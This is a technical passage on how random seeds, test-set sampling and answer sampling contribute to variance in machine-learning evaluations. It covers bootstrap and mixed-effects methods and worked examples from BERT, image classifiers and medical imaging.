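If runs differ because they learned different solutions, there should be some trace of this inside the networks, even on ordinary data. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, looked for such a trace in the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues. They recorded the outputs of each layer's neurons on ordinary MNLI sentences and used three measures of how much these outputs differed between runs. One of them, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one network's outputs to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

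The reference was the run with the highest accuracy on the HANS sentences where word overlap misleads. The more a run's internal outputs differed from the reference's, the more its HANS accuracy tended to differ too. Averaged over layers, the rank correlation was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the distance measure. Noise in the HANS test set can't explain this correlation, because the distances come from other sentences. The correlation is therefore good evidence that part of the spread in HANS accuracy reflects real differences between the networks.

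The same approach failed in other cases. For 100 smaller BERT models with different pre-training and fine-tuning seeds, the correlations were 0.20 to 0.24 on a stress test with antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 on one with numbers. For 100 image classifiers tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, they averaged about 0.05. Runs can still differ when the correlation is low, as BERT runs do on the numerical stress test, where they differ far more than chance would explain. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these cases, or that variation from two kinds of seed is harder to account for.

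The method cannot predict which run will do best on shifted data, because choosing the reference requires scores on that data. It also does not identify the rule a run has learned.

### Counting brackets or checking their order

When researchers design a task, they can know which rules would solve it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could solve the task by counting or by checking the nesting. The shifted test set consisted of 1,000 strings such as "())(", with equal numbers in the wrong order. A model that counts accepts all of these strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them all.

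All the models reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution. On the shifted strings, with nesting as the correct rule, 66 scored 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. Another 18 followed a rule that nobody had planned for, accepting a string if it began with an opening bracket. They scored about 55%, because about 55% of the shifted strings begin with a closing bracket. That accuracy is close to what guessing would produce, but these 18 models gave nearly identical answers, whereas two models that were guessing would agree on only about half of the strings.

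Li and colleagues see the clusters as support for the view that models either follow a rule or don't. That seems too strong, since only 53% of the models settled below 20% or above 80% accuracy, and models with three layers varied widely. The models also differed in their settings, not only in the seed. All 18 that relied on the first symbol had one layer and no weight decay, but the other 12 models with those settings learned to count, so the seed probably explains the difference between these two groups. The architecture matters too. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, an earlier paper on the same models by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), reports that LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently learned the nesting rule from the same kind of data.

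A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the seed. Li and colleagues examined 79 language models trained with the same settings to turn statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model has to move the main clause's auxiliary verb, "does", to the front, but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will move "doesn't". Both rules give the same result on the training sentences. All 79 models were perfect in distribution, but under shift they formed two clusters, one for each rule.

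Internal differences on ordinary sentences again helped to predict shifted behaviour. In 59 of the 79 models, some part of the attention mechanism, which controls the words the network draws on, focused on the main clause's auxiliary. This feature predicted whether a model would follow the correct rule, with an AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. Yet disabling it changed shifted accuracy by less than a point on average. In the bracket task, disabling one kind of attention pattern associated with the nesting rule even made models follow that rule more closely. An internal pattern can therefore indicate which rule a model has learned without causing the model to follow it.

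These experiments show that models can learn different rules with equal in-distribution accuracy, and that the seed can determine which rule a model learns. They don't show how often this happens with natural data, because Li and colleagues chose tasks that two simple rules solve perfectly and tested the models on examples where the rules disagree. The 100 BERT runs were not trained on a task like this. Their accuracies on HANS sentences with misleading word overlap ranged from 5% to 55%, so none of them followed either the word-overlap rule or the correct one throughout.

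## Comparing training methods when runs and test sets both vary

Researchers usually compare two training methods by training a few networks with each and comparing their mean scores on one test set. The gap between the means depends on which training runs and test examples they happened to get. A standard error that accounts for only one of these understates the uncertainty of a general claim about the methods.

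### Three terms in the variance of a mean

Suppose we train R runs with one method and test them all on the same n examples. We can write the result of run r on example i as a sum, as we did for runs and domains:

result = μ + a_r + b_i + c_ri.

Here μ is the method's accuracy over all possible runs and examples, a_r is how much better run r is than the average run, b_i is how easy example i is, and c_ri is whatever is specific to that run on that example. If these have variances σ_run², σ_ex² and σ_int², the variance of the mean score is

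σ_run²/R + σ_ex²/n + σ_int²/(Rn).

The run term reflects which R runs we got, and σ_run² is the distribution-wise variance. Testing on more examples doesn't reduce this term.

The example term reflects which n examples we drew, and σ_ex² is the variance of the per-example error rates. We evaluate every run on the same test set, so adding runs doesn't reduce this term.

The interaction term covers cases where a particular run misses a particular example by chance, and it shrinks as the number of runs or examples grows. For a single run, it is nearly the same as the independent-errors baseline.

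In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment, the three terms for a single run have standard deviations of about 0.03, 0.18 and 0.14 points. Averaging all 60,000 runs nearly eliminates the first and third terms, but the second remains, so the mean still has a standard error of 0.18 points as an estimate of accuracy on new pictures.

For a comparison of methods A and B on the same examples, with R separate runs each, the variance of the difference is

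(σ_run,A² + σ_run,B²)/R + Var(e_A,i − e_B,i)/n + (σ_int,A² + σ_int,B²)/(Rn),

where e_A,i and e_B,i are the two methods' error rates on example i. The example term is now small if both methods find the same examples hard. Runs can also come in pairs, for instance when both methods start from the same pre-trained networks. The run term is then Var(a_A − a_B)/R, which is smaller if a good starting point helps both methods. A claim about several shifted domains needs a further term for differences between domains.

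### More runs or more test examples

Suppose each method's accuracy on a shifted distribution has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. In squared percentage points, the two methods' run terms then add up to 2 × 1.5²/R = 4.5/R. If the difference between the methods' per-example error rates has a standard deviation of 20 points, the example term is 400/n. If two runs of the same method differ in correctness on 16% of examples, the interaction variance for each method is half of that, 0.08 or 800 squared points, so the interaction term for the two methods together is 1,600/(Rn).

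| Runs per method | Examples | Run term | Example term | Interaction term | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 300 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 0.53 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 6,000 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.0 points |

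Doubling the test set helps slightly more than doubling the runs when there are 300 examples, but it helps very little when there are 3,000. Either doubling halves the interaction term, so which one helps more depends on whether the run term or the example term is larger. Here the two terms are equal at about 89 examples per run. The choice also depends on the resources available, since a run takes computing time and a new shifted example may need a doctor to label it.

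We can estimate these terms from the two tables of results, but adding the observed contributions from runs and examples counts the interaction twice. This is because the variance of the scores across runs contains σ_int²/n as well as σ_run², and the variance of the column averages across examples contains σ_int²/R. For 5 runs and 300 examples, the sum is 4.4 instead of 3.3. Subtracting the interaction term once corrects this.

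### Resampling runs and examples

*The MultiBERTs*, by Sellam and colleagues, introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which extends the bootstrap over test examples to runs. It works as follows:

1. Draw as many seeds as there are runs, at random with replacement.
2. Separately, draw as many test examples as the test set contains, also with replacement.
3. Score each drawn run on the drawn examples and average over the runs.
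4. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty of the mean score.

To compare two methods, the procedure computes the difference between their averages in each repetition. In a paired design, each run of one method starts from the same pre-trained network as a run of the other, and both methods use the same drawn seeds and examples. In an unpaired design, the methods share the drawn examples, but the procedure draws seeds separately for each. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign. If each pre-trained network has several fine-tuning runs, the procedure first averages over them, so that the pre-trained networks remain the sampling units.

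Sellam and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in 25 BERT models that they had pre-trained with different seeds. Their test set, Winogender, has 720 template sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between the gender a model associates with each occupation and the actual share of women in it. Continuing to train each model on text with swapped pronouns reduced the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (paired comparison, p = 0.001).

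They also pre-trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start, which lowered the average further, from 0.256 to 0.192. This comparison was unpaired, and the p-value depended on what they resampled:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Each p-value is for a different claim. The p-value of 0.005 is strong evidence that pre-training from the start reduces average bias on these 60 occupations. The p-value of 0.053 is for how these 50 models would compare on other occupations. For new models and new occupations, the p-value is 0.132, which is weak evidence.

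If the resampled differences are roughly normal, the three p-values imply standard errors of about 0.027, 0.041 and 0.057. Adding the variances for the first two gives a standard error of only 0.049. The gap between this and 0.057 may come from a known flaw of this kind of resampling, which counts the interaction term three times, through the seeds, the examples and their combination. The proof in *The MultiBERTs* treats the interaction as negligible, which is true for large numbers of seeds and examples.

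Statisticians had studied the same procedure earlier, for tables with, for example, customers as rows and films as columns. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) resamples rows and columns and keeps the cells where they meet. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof by McCullagh that no exact bootstrap exists for such tables, and that resampling both sides independently slightly overestimates the variance. In the worked example with 5 runs and 300 examples, the Multi-Bootstrap would give a standard error of about 2.2 points instead of 1.8. But it can underestimate the standard error when there are few runs. With 5 runs and a very large test set, it would give 0.85 instead of 0.95, because resampling five runs understates their spread.

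### The average run and the next run

The Multi-Bootstrap measures the uncertainty of an average over runs, not how much individual runs differ. Among the 25 original BERT models, the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. With 25 seeds, the standard error of the average due to seeds is a fifth of the standard deviation between seeds. With 2,500 seeds it would be a fiftieth, though the models would differ from each other as much as before.

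Someone who will train only one network needs to know how often the better method produces the better network. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose estimating this probability by pairing runs of the two methods and counting wins. They call a difference significant if the confidence interval for the probability lies above 50%, and meaningful if its upper end also exceeds 75%. In their worked example, a method that is 1 point better on average would win 68% of the time, no matter how precisely we measured that lead. It would need a lead of 1.4 points to win 75% of the time.

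In simulations based on five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues found that comparing one run per method led to false claims of improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. With 50 runs, their proposed test made false claims about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Comparing means over 50 runs missed about 90%, but this is weak evidence against comparing means, because they required a gap of two standard deviations of a single run. They chose that threshold to match typical published improvements, and it doesn't fall as runs are added.

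*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reports a statistically significant difference between two language models that would often reverse with a different seed. It compares BERT and XLM-RoBERTa over 50 seeds, which also changed the training subset. The models were tested on 600,000 reviews, so noise from the choice of test examples is negligible. With 3,000 training reviews, BERT was ahead on average (p = 0.037). For 50 paired scores, this p-value corresponds to a mean lead of about 0.3 standard deviations of the paired differences, so BERT would win with roughly 60% of seeds, even though each seed's score already averages 20 networks.

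### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model can estimate many sources of variation at once. It describes each result as a sum of fixed effects, such as the training method, and random effects, such as the example, the seed or a hyperparameter, which it treats as draws from normal distributions. In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) test whether two methods differ by fitting one model with a method effect and one without, then comparing how well the two explain the data. They also estimate the variance of each random effect to find out where the variation comes from.

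Their example is a published fine-tuning method for text summarization, which they compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Scores measure the overlap with summaries that people wrote. With the best settings the new method was ahead, by 44.7 to 44.2. Averaged over all 30 combinations of settings and seeds from the published search, it scored 41.1 and lost. These are the variance components for the new method:

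| Source | Share of variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Text to be summarized | 55.8% | 9.6 points |
| Regularization strength | 15.0% | 5.0 points |
| Random seed | 0.7% | 1.1 points |
| Noise distribution | 0.3% | 0.7 points |
| Residual | 27.1% | 6.8 points |

Hagmann and colleagues call the seed's contribution negligible, which is true for the score of a single summary but not for the mean over a test set. Averaging over 10,000 texts would reduce the texts' contribution from 9.6 points to 0.1, but the seed would still contribute 1.1 points, twice the new method's lead under the best settings. The 1.1-point estimate is rough because there were only five seeds. It also leaves out any effect of the seed that depends on the other settings, which is counted in the residual.

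A related weakness of the significance tests is that their equations include an effect for each text but none for each run. They treat the results of one run as independent after adjusting for text difficulty, so the p-values below 0.0001 apply to the networks that Hagmann and colleagues trained, not to new runs. Adding a random effect for each run would fix this.

They also compute a reliability coefficient, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between examples:

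φ = σ_ex²/(σ_ex² + all other variance components).

They cite a convention in which φ values below 50% are poor, 50% to 75% moderate, 75% to 90% good, and above 90% excellent. For the summarization results, φ is moderate on two measures and poor on the third.

A high φ means that runs mostly agree on which examples are hard, but the test set may still be unable to distinguish between runs. For right-or-wrong results with runs as the only other source of variation, φ equals Var(e_i)/(ē(1 − ē)), the value that error consistency takes when errors are independent. On Jordan's CIFAR-10 results, φ is about 0.6, which is moderate, although only 5% of the variance in test scores reflects real differences between runs. Finding out whether runs differ requires treating the runs, not the examples, as the objects being measured.

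Mixed-effects models are most useful when the effect of a method depends on the input. For example, one new summarization method improved results mainly on easy-to-read texts with few rare words, which made up less than a quarter of the test data. The same kind of analysis could show which properties of shifted examples make one method better than another.

### Which sources of variation to include

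Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variance separately on image classification and segmentation, two language tasks and a protein-binding task. For each source within training, they trained 200 times, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Random initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order or repeating the hyperparameter search.

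Most of the variance from data was probably test-set noise rather than an effect of training on different data. Each resampling changed both the training set and the test set, and on the three classification tasks the binomial baseline for a finite test set roughly matched the resulting spread. That baseline is appropriate because every network was evaluated on a new test set.

Holding a source fixed makes all runs share its luck. If the scores of k runs have variance v and correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

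v/k + (k − 1)ρv/k,

which approaches ρv as k grows. Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying only the initial weights was never worth more than about two fully independent repetitions, no matter how many runs they averaged. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was worth between 2 and 100, depending on the task, and 100 such runs took 21 hours instead of 1,070.

Pre-training can create the same problem. Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pre-trained networks with ten seeds each, and the pre-training seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in accuracy under shift. With ρ = 0.736, the mean of a hundred fine-tuning runs from one pre-trained network is about as precise as the mean of 1.4 independent runs. Their smaller grid of seven networks gave 89.9%, but the estimate from the random sample is more reliable. These are small networks trained on synthetic statements,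 so the share may be very different for large language models.

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, objects to comparisons that vary only the seed. Most seeds yield networks that nobody would choose, so they are unsuitable for comparing the best networks that two architectures can produce. Comparing everything the architectures can produce requires varying all the hyperparameters, because the seeds cover only a small, biased part of that range. Of 85 language-processing papers that Bethard examined, 24 compared methods by varying only the seed and another 24 used a single fixed seed. The summarization example supports the objection, since the winner changed with the settings.

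The objection is weaker when the training procedure is fixed. A hospital that retrains a classifier every year with the same published settings will get another run of that procedure, so runs that differ only in the seed are the right sample. Bethard allows for this in a footnote about cases where only the seed can vary. Underspecification also concerns what a given procedure leaves open, so varying the hyperparameters would mix in differences that the researcher caused. The conclusion then has to name the settings, because a method that does better over 50 seeds with one learning rate may not do better with another.

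Bethard also recommends choosing the seed by validation score, like any other hyperparameter. This worked for BERT-large on MRPC but gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10. In the speech-recognition study, the seed that did best on ordinary recordings did worst under shift.

### Sampling answers and retraining

Chatbots that sample their answers add another source of variation. In December 2025, Wang split the noise in language-model evaluations into two parts. Prediction noise comes from the random choice of answers, and data noise from the choice of questions. If D is the difference between two models' results on a question, then

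variance of D = variance across questions of the average D + average variance of D within a question.

The first part is data noise and the second is prediction noise. Averaging K answers per question divides the second by K and leaves the first unchanged. Wang gives these approximate figures for two typical models on HumanEval:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
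|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. Wang attributes this to the similarity of current models, which have difficulty with the same questions. Sampling many answers per question can therefore reveal differences several times smaller than sampling one can.

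There are exceptions, such as CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 (a setting that controls how random the answers are), but data noise was larger at 0.2. The total noise hardly changed. Wang's rule of thumb for many benchmarks is that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. This is the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models near 50% on 500 questions, it is 2.2 points.

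None of this measures what would happen if somebody trained the models again. Wang mentions training seeds as a possible source of prediction noise, but says the shortcut for computing that noise fails for them because a training seed affects all the answers at once. With K answers per question, sampling adds a fourth term, σ_ans²/(RKn), to the variance of a mean score. Asking more questions, or sampling more answers to each, does not reduce the σ_run²/R term.

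A standard deviation across seeds may not measure variation between training runs. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three seeds on five tasks. But the three seeds are evaluations of the same trained model at a temperature of zero, where answers barely vary. The benchmark's documentation warns against using these figures to compare models, because they leave out variation from the choice of test items.

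In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) compared how much sampling and retraining change an image generator's FID, which measures how far the statistics of a set of generated images are from those of real ones. They trained 25 copies of the generator and had each produce ten sets of 50,000 images. The standard deviation of FID was 0.137 between sets from the same network and 0.438 between networks, 3.2 times as large. Generating more sets from each network would reduce the error in the mean FID due to sampling, but not the error due to retraining.

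Dufour and colleagues also varied the sources of randomness in training one at a time. The standard deviation of FID was 0.336 when they varied the random noise that this kind of training adds at every step, 0.294 for the initial weights and 0.221 for the order of the data. When they fixed all three and retrained, tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic still changed the weights by 5% to 6%, but FID varied by only 0.047. FID doesn't measure accuracy and the study has no distribution shift, so the ratio of 3.2 doesn't carry over to classifiers.

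### A seed term for medical imaging

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, which Sanchez and colleagues published in November 2025, adds retraining to an existing model of false claims in medical imaging. The existing model takes the lead of one method over another and estimates the probability that the true order is the reverse. For segmentation, in which a network outlines an organ or tumour, Sanchez and colleagues replace the squared standard error of the lead by

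SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across seeds. They set both to 1 point. The added part has a standard deviation of 1.4 points and doesn't shrink as the test set grows. A lead of 1 point would therefore be in the wrong direction at least 24% of the time, even with millions of patients, and only leads above about 2.3 points could ever bring the risk below 5%.

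The correction has the right form for comparing methods with one run each, provided that δ² is the distribution-wise variance. But the value of 1 point comes from published scores on test sets of 16 to 188 cases, and such scores contain test-set noise. When two runs of a classifier differ in correctness on 2% of 100 cases, independent errors alone give a standard deviation of √(0.02/200), or 1 point, even if the runs are equally accurate on the distribution.

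The original standard error already includes this noise, because it reflects how the two networks' results differ from case to case. Adding δ² counts it twice. This overcounting is proportionally larger on a large test set. With 10,000 cases, independent errors would contribute only 0.1 points, but the formula would still add the full 1 point for each method.

Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They expect less variability on larger test sets and say their model may overestimate false claims there, though differences within patient subgroups may remain large. Their estimates for individual tasks ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points, and some of this is probably real. A better calculation would first subtract the independent-errors baseline, or its equivalent for scores that are not simple averages, from each published variance.

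Under distribution shift, the real seed term can also be much larger than 1 point. At the Camelyon17 test hospital, the standard deviation across seeds was 6.4 points. By the same formula, a method would need a lead of about 15 points with one run per method, while 5 points would be enough with ten runs per method.

### Variance budgets from 2026

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compares the standard deviation of its three Greek-reasoning runs, 4.4 points, with a margin of error of 3.4 points for a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and describes training variance as roughly twice as large. If 3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the corresponding standard error is 1.7 points and the ratio is about 2.5. To detect a difference of Δ points with 90% power, the study calculates that each recipe needs

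2 × (3.24 × 4.4/Δ)²

seeds, which is about 11 for its largest effect of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2 points. These numbers are very uncertain. If the true standard deviation were 2.3 points, the lower end of the 95% interval, 3 seeds would do for the largest effect.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, analyse an agent that operates websites. They fine-tuned it to correct three specific mistakes, using three separate batches of training data and eight seeds for each. The outcome is how often the agent takes the right action on held-out screenshots. Squaring their standard deviations gives these shares of the variance:

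| Source | Stopping when done | Clicking the right field | Clicking a distant filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of training data | 16% | 21% | 48% |
| Training seed | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Residual, including run-to-run nondeterminism | 53% | 35% | 34% |
| Choice of screenshots | 23% | 35% | 7% |

Sahu and Pandey conclude that evaluation variance is negligible, but by this they mean that a fixed network gets the same score when they test it again. The choice of screenshots, which is the source of variance that comes from having a finite test set, accounts for up to a third of the variance. They also find that the seed explains little, but retraining still matters a great deal. Training the same configuration twice gave success rates of 5% and 86% on the hardest task, and their analysis counts such differences as residual variance instead of attributing them to the seed. The shares for training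 data are rough, since each comes from only three batches.

A share of variance that looks substantial can be due to chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares four variants of a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into interpretable parts. Each variant has three seeds, with nine saved copies per run. On two standard measures, the variants accounted for only 9% and 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from seeds and saved copies. With this design, independent noise would give the variants about 3% of the variance on average and more than 8% about one time in twenty, so these two measures provide little evidence that the variants differ.
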